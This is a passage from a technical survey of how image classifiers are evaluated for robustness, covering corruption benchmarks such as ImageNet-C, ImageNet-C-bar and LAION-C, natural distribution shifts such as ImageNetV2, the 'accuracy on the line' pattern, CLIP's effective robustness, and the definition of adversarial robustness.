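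To measure this resemblance, Mintun and colleagues run clean and altered versions of the same images through an ordinary classifier and record how the values in its last hidden layer change. The average change, $f(t)$, is a numerical description of the alteration $t$. The distance between an augmentation method and a corruption is then

$$d=\min_{a\in A}\Big\|\,f(a)-\mathbb{E}_{c}\big[f(c)\big]\Big\|$$

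where $A$ is a large random sample of the alterations that the method produces, and $\mathbb{E}_c$ averages over random instances of the corruption. They use the closest alteration instead of the average one because a few similar training images are enough. When they trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it.

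"On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness" tests a measure of the distance between corrupted images and a model's training images. The test used small-image classifiers, trained with all 512 combinations of nine simple image operations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, distance and error had a rank correlation above 0.6, so models generally made fewer mistakes on corruptions that resembled their training images. Brightness was one of the three exceptions.

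A model could therefore score well on ImageNet-C more because its training augmentations resemble the test corruptions than because it is robust in general. To test this, Mintun and colleagues built a second benchmark, ImageNet-C-bar. They wrote 30 new corruptions and chose the ten that differed most from the original 15, while keeping the set about as hard as the original for an ordinarily trained model. They settled on this selection method before looking at results for any augmentation method. The ten include sparkles, concentric waves and a checkerboard that hides parts of the picture.

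The table gives error rates for ResNet-50. Each gain is the reduction in error compared with ordinary training on the same benchmark.

| Training method | ImageNet-C error (%) | ImageNet-C-bar error (%) | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylized ImageNet | 52.4 | 55.8 | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
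| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| ANT | 48.8 | 53.9 | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Every method's gain was smaller on the new corruptions than on ImageNet-C. Patch Gaussian and AugMix were practically tied on ImageNet-C, but AugMix kept about 60% of its gain and Patch Gaussian kept about an eighth. This fits the idea that training on a narrow kind of damage helps mainly with similar damage. DeepAugment combined with AugMix kept just over half of its gain but had the lowest error on both tests.

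Mintun and colleagues tested one possible explanation, that ImageNet-C-bar is simply harder for good models, on five models that do not rely mainly on augmentation. They found no consistent drop in performance. A small vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, had an error of 44.5% on ImageNet-C and 41.1% on ImageNet-C-bar. The error of a large network first trained on a huge, loosely labelled image collection rose only from 38.1% to 39.2%.

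How much of a gain carries over depends on which ten corruptions the new test contains. Without the checkerboard and one type of noise, Patch Gaussian's error would be 57.2% and AutoAugment's 57.3%, almost the same as the 57.4% for ordinary training. Mintun and colleagues compare the 15 corruptions to a test set of only 15 examples, and recommend keeping a separate set of dissimilar corruptions for the final test. The four extra corruptions supplied with ImageNet-C are too similar to the main 15 to serve as that set.

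The same problem appears in the 2026 results of Yang and colleagues, who used a newer kind of method. During training, it keeps the half of a layer's filters whose outputs change least when an image is degraded, and replaces the rest with flipped, transposed or reordered copies of the ones it kept. For a network trained with AugMix, this lowered mCE on ImageNet-C from 72.8 to 68.1, but raised the corresponding score on ImageNet-C-bar from 74.8 to 75.4. An ordinary ResNet-50 improved by 4.3 points on ImageNet-C and 1.2 points on ImageNet-C-bar. VGG-19 was an exception and improved more on ImageNet-C-bar.

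Gains on ImageNet-C do not always shrink on other corruptions, however. The same paper compares an ordinary ResNet-50 with one trained by a modern recipe that combines stronger augmentation with better optimisation. The recipe improved the score by 10.2 points on ImageNet-C and 13.3 on ImageNet-C-bar. A recipe designed to raise general accuracy may be less likely to fit one particular set of corruptions, though two benchmarks are not enough to establish that.

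### Photographs taken with a real camera

ImageNet-C and ImageNet-C-bar use a program to damage finished digital images. In practice, much of the damage happens earlier, when light reaches the camera's sensor. Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, built a test called ImageNet-ES to cover that stage. In a dark room, they displayed 2,000 ImageNet pictures on a screen and photographed them with the ceiling lamps on and off. They varied the camera's sensitivity to light, shutter speed and lens opening, and collected 202,000 photographs.

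A ResNet-50 was then fine-tuned (trained further) with different kinds of image augmentation. Adding the augmentation methods AugMix and DeepAugment to basic colour changes raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 51.7% to 57.4%, but accuracy on the photographs in ImageNet-ES went from 50.4% to 49.1%. That drop is small and could be chance, but the 5.7-point gain on simulated corruptions clearly brought no similar gain on the photographs.

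One weakness of the experiment is that its fine-tuning used only about 1,000 original images, while AugMix and DeepAugment are normally applied to the whole ImageNet training set. The same paper also reports a contrary result. A published ResNet-50 trained with both methods scored 61.4% on photographs taken at 27 manual camera settings, against 50.2% for an ordinary ResNet-50. But it was also trained on a larger image collection, which may explain its advantage.

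A screen gives off its own light, so room lighting has a limited effect on the picture. In *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, Baek, Han and colleagues (2025) used six lighting settings and objects that do not emit light for a successor dataset, ImageNet-ES Diverse. *Measurement Plasticity* (2025) specifies that these objects were printed pictures and describes them as more realistic for testing room lighting. The next table gives accuracy on photographs taken with the camera's automatic exposure.

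| Model | Original images (%) | Photographs of a screen (%) | Photographs of prints (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.0 | 32.1 | 17.6 |
| ResNet-50 with DeepAugment, AugMix and more training images | 87.0 | 53.2 | 36.2 |
| SwinV2-B | 91.9 | 60.0 | 30.8 |
| OpenCLIP-h | 94.9 | 79.0 | 45.5 |
| DINOv2-g | 94.7 | 84.3 | 62.8 |

OpenCLIP-h is a vision-language model that learned from about two billion image-text pairs, and DINOv2-g learned from 142 million selected images without labels. Both do far better than the ordinary ResNet-50, which suggests that larger training sets help. But both are also larger networks, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the data. Even DINOv2-g loses about 32 points on the printed pictures.

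Part of that loss comes from the camera rather than the classifier. Baek and colleagues tried a method that photographs each scene at several settings and keeps the picture that the model classifies most confidently. Without changing any model, the method raised accuracy on the prints from 34.2% with automatic exposure to 59.8%, averaged over the models they tested. Some of the chosen photographs look too dark or too bright to a person. A benchmark of already damaged files cannot measure this kind of improvement, because the tester cannot retake the pictures.

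### LAION-C and models trained on web images

The corruptions in ImageNet-C are probably unfamiliar to a model trained only on ImageNet, but much less so to one trained on billions of web images. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION, a public collection of web images with text, and easily found noisy, blurred, foggy and compressed images like those in ImageNet-C. A web-trained model may therefore do well on the benchmark because it was trained on similar images.

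For some purposes, it doesn't matter why a model scores well. Someone who needs a classifier for blurry phone pictures benefits if the model was trained on many of them, and ImageNet-C still measures how well it handles blur. But the score then no longer supports conclusions about kinds of damage that were absent from the training data.

Li and colleagues therefore designed six distortions that hardly ever occur naturally. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of other photographs, and another redraws it in short vertical lines. A third, called "glitched", shifts strips of the picture and displaces its colours. Two more cover the picture with geometric shapes or with small patches of other photographs, called stickers. The last makes alternate squares lighter and darker. Each distortion has five levels of intensity. The test uses 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair, so random guessing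 gives about 6% accuracy.

To check that LAION-C's images are less familiar than ImageNet-C's, the LAION-C paper compares features of each benchmark with features of LAION images, using a standard measure of distance between image collections. The distance was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C. The paper also notes that models find LAION-C harder, but that is weaker evidence because an image can be hard when it has lost information, and the paper sets the highest distortion intensities so that either people or a mid-sized model would do no better than guessing.

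The distorted images still contain usable information. After Li and colleagues fine-tuned a large model on distorted training images, its accuracy rose from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines and from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics. These scores don't fairly measure robustness, because the model was trained on the distortions used in the test, but they show that some of its earlier mistakes were avoidable.

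Among 40 models that scored at least 60% on ImageNet-C, the rankings on the two benchmarks had a Kendall correlation of 0.66, which means that, ties aside, about 83% of pairs of models came in the same order on both. ImageNet-C scores are thus a fair guide to which of two models will handle strange distortions better, but they predict poorly how well either will do. BEiT-v2-L, for example, scored 87.4% on clean ImageNet images but 11.8% on pictures covered with geometric shapes.

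### Human observers and chat models

Li and colleagues also tested 19 students in a darkened laboratory. Each student saw a distorted picture for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to choose one of the 16 classes. The table compares their accuracy with that of four models, including two chatbots that accept images.

| | Mosaic | Vertical lines | Glitched | Light and dark squares | Geometric shapes | Stickers | Average |
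|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-G | 48.8 | 53.6 | 70.8 | 97.2 | 81.0 | 53.4 | 67.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 28.0 | 18.8 | 20.8 | 23.4 | 21.2 | 7.0 | 19.9 |
| GPT-4o | 42.8 | 45.4 | 65.1 | 80.1 | 54.2 | 36.5 | 54.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 34.9 | 37.0 | 46.2 | 84.4 | 60.9 | 38.1 | 50.2 |
| Best human | 58.0 | 55.3 | 78.7 | 63.4 | 40.4 | 35.7 | 55.2 |
| Average human | 50.8 | 43.6 | 71.0 | 53.1 | 34.3 | 29.1 | 47.0 |

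The best classifiers beat the best people on average, whereas earlier studies on simpler distortions found the opposite. EVA-02, the leader on ordinary ImageNet accuracy, scored 66.8%, just behind the related model EVA-G. Most of the models' advantage came from the last three distortions. People did slightly better than every model on mosaics, glitched images and the strongest version of the vertical lines.

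Each student saw only two of the six distortions, so about six people judged each distortion. The "best human" result therefore combines the top scorers on different distortions. The time limit also matters, because people might do better with a minute to study each picture.

The sticker results need particular caution. The stickers hide about 66% of the object at the lowest intensity and 92% at the highest, and Li and colleagues suspect that models recognise some of these images from the background, as a person might guess "boat" from a strip of water. Using the background is a real ability, but it could fail when an object appears in an unusual place.

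GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro classified 48,000 distorted images in the test, with instructions that described the 16 classes and required them to always choose one. Both did better than the average student but worse than the best dedicated classifiers. Both models date from 2024, so their scores can serve as a comparison for newer chatbots but not as an estimate of how well newer chatbots would do.

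Models and people also made different mistakes. Li and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 1 means two observers err on exactly the same images and 0 means no more overlap than chance. No model's agreement with the students was much above 0.4, even though models had become more accurate on distorted images.

### Shape and texture

One well-known explanation for why classifiers fail on corrupted images is that they rely heavily on texture. In 2019, Geirhos and colleagues found that networks trained on ImageNet recognise objects mainly by texture, such as fur or scales, while people rely mainly on shape. Noise and blur can destroy fine texture but leave an outline visible, so a model that relied more on shape should be more robust.

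The test for shape bias uses pictures with conflicting cues, such as a bear's outline filled with the texture of clocks. Among answers that name either the shape or the texture, shape bias is the fraction that name the shape. People score about 0.96 and an ordinary ResNet-50 about 0.21. Geirhos and colleagues also created Stylized ImageNet, which repaints ImageNet pictures in artistic styles so that texture no longer indicates the class. Training on it improved corruption robustness, but that alone does not show that greater use of shape was the cause.

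Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, tested the explanation on 48 models. All had the ResNet-50 design and none used outside data, so they differed only in training method. Gavrikov and Keuper ran every test themselves with the same software, and measured robustness as average accuracy on ImageNet-C, ImageNet-C-bar and a collection of naturally difficult photographs.

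Shape bias did not predict robustness well. Among models trained without adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the model, shape bias and robustness were not significantly correlated. Among adversarially trained models, robustness first rose with shape bias and then fell. Models with more shape bias were consistently less accurate on clean images. A preference for coarse image structure over fine detail, another supposed source of robustness, was no better as a general explanation.

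These results are correlations among existing models. The robustness score also includes the difficult photographs, which involve more than image damage. A shape preference could still help in combination with something else. But the evidence counts against substituting shape bias for testing on corrupted images, since two models can have similar shape bias and very different robustness.

Across the 48 models, accuracy on ImageNet-C-bar had an average rank correlation of 0.83 with accuracy on the other tests, apart from Stylized ImageNet and adversarial attacks. Gavrikov and Keuper suggest ImageNet-C-bar for researchers who can run only one robustness test, partly because it has fewer corruptions than ImageNet-C.

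Changing textures can still be useful in training even if shape bias is a poor explanation. Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, trained classifiers on a mix of real and generated images, some restyled to look like paintings. Combined with other augmentation, this gave 93.54% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, a record at the time. The researchers suspect that restyling helps because it replaces the unrealistic textures of generated images, which would be a different benefit from teaching a model to prefer shape.

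## Whether clean accuracy predicts accuracy on new data

Most of the tests described so far damage existing pictures. Under a natural distribution shift, the test images are new and unaltered, and differ from the training images only in how, when or where they were collected. Classifiers usually lose accuracy under these shifts too, but for most models, clean accuracy predicts accuracy on the new images almost exactly. The extra test sets are therefore unnecessary for many comparisons between ordinary ImageNet classifiers, but they are needed for models trained on other data and for shifts that remove a misleading cue.

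### A second ImageNet test set

For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set, ImageNetV2, by repeating as closely as they could the steps that had produced ImageNet's validation images. They took photographs from Flickr, the source of much of ImageNet, that had been uploaded in about the same period as ImageNet's. They then showed paid online workers grids of 48 pictures and asked them to select those that contained a given object, such as a goldfish. At least ten workers saw each picture. A picture's selection frequency is the share of those workers who selected it.

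The grids also contained original validation images, so Recht and colleagues could match the new set to the old one. If 40% of ImageNet's goldfish pictures had a selection frequency between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new goldfish pictures came from that range. The researchers chose ten pictures for each of 1,000 classes and also checked the resulting test set of 10,000 by hand.

Every model did worse on the new pictures, typically by 11 to 14 points.

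| Model | ImageNet (%) | ImageNetV2 (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher vectors (a method older than AlexNet) | 35.1 | 24.1 | 11.0 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2 | 61.9 | 12.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 |
| PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 |

Chance cannot explain drops of this size, because the margin of error on 10,000 images is at most about one point either way. A more worrying possibility was that researchers had tuned their designs to the original validation images. In that case, recent models should have gained less on the new pictures than on the old ones. They gained slightly more, as the fitted line shows:

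$$\mathrm{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.11\cdot \mathrm{acc}_{\text{orig}} - 20.2\%$$

For each extra point of accuracy on ImageNet, models tended to gain 1.11 points on ImageNetV2. Recht and colleagues therefore consider overfitting to the test set an unlikely cause of the drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2, though they note that overfitting would not show up in this comparison if it lowered every model's accuracy by the same amount.

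They suspect instead that the new pictures are a little harder. To see how much the choice of pictures matters, they built two more test sets from the same candidates. When they took only pictures with a selection frequency of at least 0.7, the average drop shrank from 11.8 points to 3.2. When they took the ten most frequently selected pictures in each class, accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original ImageNet. All three sets have correct labels, yet average accuracy differs by about 14 points between the easiest and the hardest.

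### How noisy measurements made the new pictures harder

Recht and colleagues tried to make the two sets equally easy for people. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) showed that Recht and colleagues' matching procedure could not quite do this, because ten workers give only a rough estimate of how recognisable a picture is.

They use coins to explain the problem. Suppose one pile holds rigged coins that always land heads, and another holds fair coins. Someone flips every coin ten times and picks the fair coins that landed heads every time, about one in a thousand of them. These coins have the same record as the rigged ones, but they land heads only half the time when flipped again.

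Flickr search results contain many poor matches for a class name, so some of the pictures that reached a high selection frequency did so by luck. ImageNet's pictures had already passed a check by other workers, so a high selection frequency for them was more likely to be accurate.

Engstrom and colleagues tested this by showing each picture in both sets to 40 new workers. Recht and colleagues had measured average selection frequencies of 71% for ImageNet and 73% for ImageNetV2. The new figures were 85.2% and 80.7%, which put ImageNetV2 4.5 points below ImageNet instead of two points above it. Both figures rose, probably because Engstrom and colleagues screened their workers more strictly. The bias also appeared in Recht and colleagues' own data, where matching with five workers per picture instead of ten widened the accuracy gap from 12 to 14 points.

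The size of the correction depends on the method. Reweighting ImageNetV2 by the new selection frequencies cut the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. A standard statistical correction for the remaining noise reduced it to 4.6, and a fuller model of that noise gave 3.6, plus or minus 1.5. Even by the most cautious estimate, harder pictures account for about half of the drop. The corrected slope is 1.01 rather than 1.13, so newer models seem to gain about as much on the new pictures as on the old ones.

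The correction explains the source of the drop but does not make the models less sensitive. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment in which people were about equally accurate on ImageNet and ImageNetV2. Using pictures that slightly fewer workers select can evidently lower a classifier's accuracy by several percentage points without much effect on a careful person's.

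### Accuracy on the line

The regularity of the drop matters more for evaluation than its size. If ImageNetV2 ranks models almost exactly as ImageNet does, it adds little when comparing them. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) made the best case against extra benchmarks in *Accuracy on the Line*, which showed that this pattern extends well beyond ImageNetV2. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to modern networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on shifted data against its clean accuracy.

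When models' accuracy on new data was plotted against their clean accuracy, the points often fell close to a straight line. For 219 ImageNet models tested on ImageNetV2, the line accounted for 99.6% of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.996). For 162 models that classified satellite images from later years than their training images, it accounted for 98.4%, even though the test counted only the world region where each model did worst. In tests on CIFAR-10, changing a model's size, stopping its training early or giving it as little as 1% of the training images moved it along the line.

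A high R² across such a wide range of models is less informative about how models with similar accuracy will rank. PNASNet ranked first on ImageNet and third on ImageNetV2, while the similar NASNet rose from fourth to first. Both models' accuracy on ImageNetV2 rounds to 72.2%.

### The probit scale

These lines are straightest when both axes use a probit scale. The probit of an accuracy, written $\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc})$, is the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1, and 97.7% becomes 2. The step from 84% to 98% is therefore as long as the step from 50% to 84%, which reflects how hard the last few points are to gain. A line fitted to ordinary percentages can also predict impossible accuracies. Recht and colleagues' line for CIFAR-10 has a slope of 1.69 and an offset of −72.7%, so it predicts that a model with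 40% clean accuracy would score −5% on the new images.

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how a line could arise. Each image has a difficulty $\tau$, drawn from a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Each classifier has a skill $s$ and labels an image correctly with probability $\Phi(s-\tau)$. Averaging over all images gives

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}) = \frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}$$

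A new test set changes $\mu$ and $\sigma$ but not each model's skill, so the probit of the new accuracy is a linear function of the probit of the old one. Suppose the new images are harder but equally varied, and every model's probit accuracy falls by 0.35. Models with clean accuracies of 69.1%, 84.1% and 97.7% then score 56.0%, 74.2% and 95.1%, drops of about 13, 10 and 3 points. The best model loses the least even though the three differ only in skill, so a smaller drop is poor evidence of special robustness.

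This model assumes that the same images are hard for every classifier. Miller and colleagues prove a related result that doesn't use image difficulties. They represent two classes as clouds of points in a high-dimensional space. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by $\alpha$, multiplies their spread by $\gamma$, and moves them in a random direction. For any linear classifier chosen without knowledge of that direction, the new probit accuracy is close to $\alpha/\gamma$ times the old one, and the approximation improves as the number of dimensions grows. Extra training data can contain information about the direction, so a model trained on such data may be above the line.

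### Effective robustness

Taori and colleagues use the line as a baseline. They fitted it to 78 ordinary ImageNet models, and then asked which of the 204 models in their collection did better than it predicts. Effective robustness is the difference:

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)\big)$$

Here $\mathrm{acc}_1(f)$ is the clean accuracy of model $f$, $\mathrm{acc}_2(f)$ is its accuracy on the shifted images, and $\beta$ maps clean accuracy to the accuracy on them that the line predicts. If the line predicts 60% for a model that scores 66%, the model's effective robustness is 6 points.

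A model with a positive figure is not necessarily useful. Suppose developers made this model by modifying an ordinary classifier that scored 68% on the same shifted images. The change lowered clean accuracy, which also lowered the predicted accuracy, so the new model beats its prediction by 6 points but scores 2 points lower than the original classifier. Taori and colleagues call the difference from the original relative robustness, and they want a method to improve both figures.

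One test scores a model on the frame it handles worst among about 20 neighbouring video frames. On this test, models trained on images altered to fool them had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, meaning they were that much more accurate than their clean accuracy predicted. Among ResNet-50 models, however, such training lowered accuracy on the worst frames by an average of 8.5 points.

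The collection included 86 models designed or trained specifically for robustness, but few of them scored above the line on new photographs. The clearest exceptions among accurate models were trained on far more images than ImageNet contains, and their gains were small. EfficientNet-L2, which used 300 million extra images, lost 7.5 points on ImageNetV2, compared with a predicted loss of 8.6. But a ResNet-101 trained on the same 300 million images was 0.23 points below the line.

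Effective robustness on simulated corruptions correlated only weakly (0.24) with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. Methods such as AugMix may still be worth using for noisy or blurred pictures, but a good ImageNet-C score is weak evidence that a model will classify new photographs more accurately than its clean accuracy predicts.

### Odd angles, hard photographs and drawings

ImageNetV2 changes as little as possible. Four other test sets make larger changes.

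**ObjectNet** consists of photographs that paid contributors took of familiar objects, with random backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. It shares 113 classes with ImageNet. Taori and colleagues found that clean accuracy on those classes still predicts accuracy on ObjectNet well, with an R² of 0.95.

**ImageNet-A**, from *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), contains 7,500 unaltered photographs from 200 classes. *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021) describes how its makers ran a ResNet-50 on candidate photographs and kept only those it misclassified with high confidence. The photographs were hard for that generation of models, but later models improved on them quickly. As a result of the selection, a plot of ImageNet-A accuracy against ImageNet accuracy has a sharp bend instead of following a straight line. In tests by Taori and colleagues, models weaker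 than ResNet-50 scored close to the 0.5% expected from guessing, while for stronger models each extra percentage point on ImageNet came with at least 8 points on ImageNet-A.

**ImageNet-R** contains paintings, sculptures, patterns and other renditions of 200 classes. ImageNet's workers were instructed to avoid drawings and paintings, so an ordinary ImageNet classifier has seen few of them. The training method matters much more here. DeepAugment combined with AugMix had an effective robustness of 11.2 points, and the best model with extra training data reached 29.1.

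**ImageNet-Sketch** consists of black-and-white sketches of ImageNet's classes. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) trained a small vision-language model on about 464,000 ImageNet photographs and their captions. The model scored 31.5% on ImageNet and 2.7% on the sketches.

The results on ImageNet-R suggest that "natural shift" is too broad a category to support general conclusions about training methods. Augmentation that distorts colour and texture seems to help models classify art, where colour and texture are unreliable cues, but seems to do little for ordinary photographs of objects such as chairs.

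### Why CLIP rose above the line

The main exception to the pattern was CLIP, OpenAI's vision-language model, which learned to match 400 million web images with their captions. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) tested it on seven natural shifts without training it on ImageNet's labels. CLIP reduced the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on shifted images by up to 75%. Fang and colleagues reported that its accuracy dropped 6 points on ImageNetV2, compared with 12 for most ImageNet models.

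Part of this advantage may arise because CLIP, unlike an ordinary classifier, was not trained specifically for ImageNet. That training can raise a classifier's accuracy on the clean test without raising it as much on other data. Miller and colleagues tested for this effect by running ImageNet classifiers on CIFAR-10 without training them on it. The gap in accuracy between the original CIFAR-10 test images and a newer set was smaller than for models trained on CIFAR-10, but it did not disappear. Fang and colleagues also cite work in which effective robustness fell almost steadily as developers fine-tuned a pre-trained model. A company that adapts CLIP to its own products should therefore test the adapted model, because published results for the original may not apply.

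To explain why CLIP is more accurate on new data than its clean accuracy predicts, Fang and colleagues considered the number of images, the kind of images, the captions used in training, the written class names used in testing, and the training objective. To isolate the effect of captions, they recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one model on the photographs with this text and another on the same photographs with ordinary class labels. Both models stayed close to the usual line relating clean accuracy to accuracy on new data, so captions alone brought no clear gain.

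They also ran the comparison the other way. They searched the captions of 15 million Flickr images for class names, used the matches as labels and discarded the rest of the text. A model trained this way did about as well as one trained with CLIP's method. They conclude that CLIP's robustness comes mainly from its more varied training images. Captions help indirectly, by letting researchers collect hundreds of millions of images without labeling them by hand.

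The experiments support this well for small models, but their best caption-trained ImageNet model had an accuracy below one third, and captions could matter more at higher accuracy. *Caption supervision enables robust learners* (2022) revisited the question of captions, and *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still described the cause of CLIP's robustness as an open question.

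If CLIP's robustness comes from its varied training images, the reason may just be that some of them resemble the test images. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) tested this by removing every training image that was more similar to the test images than ImageNet's images are. Models trained on the remaining images lost little accuracy and stayed far more robust than ImageNet models with the same clean accuracy, so close matches between training and test images cannot fully explain CLIP's robustness.

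Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2025) instead removed a whole kind of image from the training data. They sorted web images into about 57 million natural photographs and 16 million renditions, such as drawings and paintings. A CLIP model trained only on the photographs did much worse on renditions than one trained on a mixed sample of the same size. By adding renditions back in known amounts, they showed that accuracy on renditions depends largely on having them in the training data.

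The two results are compatible because removing the closest matches to a test sketch still leaves many other drawings in the training data. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch therefore mostly measure how well a model trained on the web handles a style that was in its training data. The experiment with renditions is much less informative about CLIP's smaller drop on ImageNetV2, which consists of ordinary photographs.

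### Where the relation weakens or reverses

Miller and colleagues also report cases where accuracy does not follow the line. In the most serious case, models look for tumours in tissue images from a hospital absent from the training data, where staining and scanning differ. Models with 95% clean accuracy scored from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95% on the new hospital's images. Averaging each design over ten training runs did not remove the spread.

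Models with better clean accuracy can even do worse on new data. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found this inverse relation in several real datasets. They also point out that earlier studies could have missed it because researchers commonly use clean accuracy to choose which models to keep. Where the relation is inverse, this discards the models that do best on shifted data before anyone has tested them on it. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that wrong labels combined with irrelevant features in the data can be enough to make the relation negative.

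A misleading cue can do the same. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of a model that learns to recognise cows by the grass around them and camels by the sand. Suppose 95% of the training pictures have the usual background. A model that uses only the background is right 95% of the time, and another that uses only the animal is right 90% of the time. If 92% of the pictures in a new test set have the usual background, the background model is still more accurate, at 92% to 90%. If only half do, its accuracy falls to 50%, while the animal model's stays at 90%. The test set with 92% usual backgrounds would support accuracy on the line, but only because the misleading cue still works there.

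In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that most leading benchmarks resemble the first test set. They derive conditions under which a shift reveals that a model relies on misleading cues, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. One condition, which Salaudeen describes in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, is that the link between cue and label must reverse or become much weaker in the new data. A straight line on a benchmark is therefore poor evidence that models avoid misleading cues, since it could equally mean that the benchmark left the cues in place.

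A benchmark can also contain both kinds of image. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, wrote a program that searches a shifted test set for images on which models with higher clean accuracy do worse. It gives each image a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights to make the correlation as negative as possible. For each of five image tests, the table lists the largest subset the program found with a correlation of −0.3 or lower.

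| Shifted test set | All images | Largest subset with a negative relation |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from a new hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 (77%) |
| Tissue images from a new hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 (41%) |
| Photographs from a different collection (VLCS) | 2,656 | 800 (30%) |
| Wildlife photographs from a new location | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) |
| Sketches, after training on other styles (PACS) | 3,929 | 250 (6%) |

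The correlation between clean and shifted accuracy was 0.86 on all the chest X-rays but −0.60 on a selected 77% of them. Models with higher clean accuracy must therefore have gained more on the remaining 23% than they lost on the selected 77%.

A program that searches through thousands of images for a negative relation might find one by chance. To guard against this, Salaudeen and colleagues selected the images using one group of models and calculated the correlation using another. The relation stayed negative when the two groups had different kinds of architecture, though its strength changed. It was positive in random subsets and almost absent in the images misclassified most often, so the selected images are not merely the hard ones.

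It is less clear what the selected images have in common. In the chest X-rays, a category of lung-lining conditions was present in 68% of the subset and 61% of the full set. That difference is too small for a doctor to identify which patients are at risk from a model with better average accuracy. Salaudeen and colleagues tested vision-language models and found a positive relation on the selected images in every image dataset. They do not treat this as proof of robustness, because these models were not trained specifically on either source and their training data may have included the public test images.

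The argument against extra benchmarks is strongest for ordinary ImageNet classifiers that will be used on ordinary photographs. If two of them differ by several points of clean accuracy, their order will rarely reverse on ImageNetV2. Even then, predicting how far accuracy will fall requires testing a few models on the new images to fit a line relating clean accuracy to new accuracy. A line fitted to ImageNet classifiers can be several points too low for a web-trained model, and there may be no line for a tumour detector at a new hospital. Those models need testing on images from the place where people will use them.

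## Adversarial robustness as a worst-case measure

A model can do well on blurred, foggy and unfamiliar images and still fail when someone designs an alteration to fool it. Adversarial robustness is a classifier's accuracy when an attacker alters each test image, within a small limit, to make that classifier fail. Ordinary classifiers typically score about 0% on the standard tests. Special training raises the score a great deal but usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Testers can only search for harmful alterations, so they may miss some and overstate a model's robustness.

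### The definition and the budget

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, the paper behind a public leaderboard of the same name, define robust accuracy as the share of images that a classifier labels correctly under every allowed change:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathbf{1}\big(f(x+\delta)=y\big)\Big]$$

Here $\delta$ is the change to the image $x$, $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single colour value, and $\varepsilon$ is the budget. The minimum is 0 if at least one allowed change produces a wrong label, and 1 otherwise. Corruption robustness uses an average over corruptions instead of this minimum.

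Average accuracy and worst-case accuracy can differ greatly. Suppose there are 100 possible alterations, and the model misclassifies each image under exactly one of them. Average accuracy is then 99%, but worst-case accuracy is 0%.

The usual budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255, and the attacker may raise or lower each value by up to 8 steps, about 3% of the range. The attacker may change all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture at once. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes images this close together as visually identical. For ImageNet the usual budget is 4/255.

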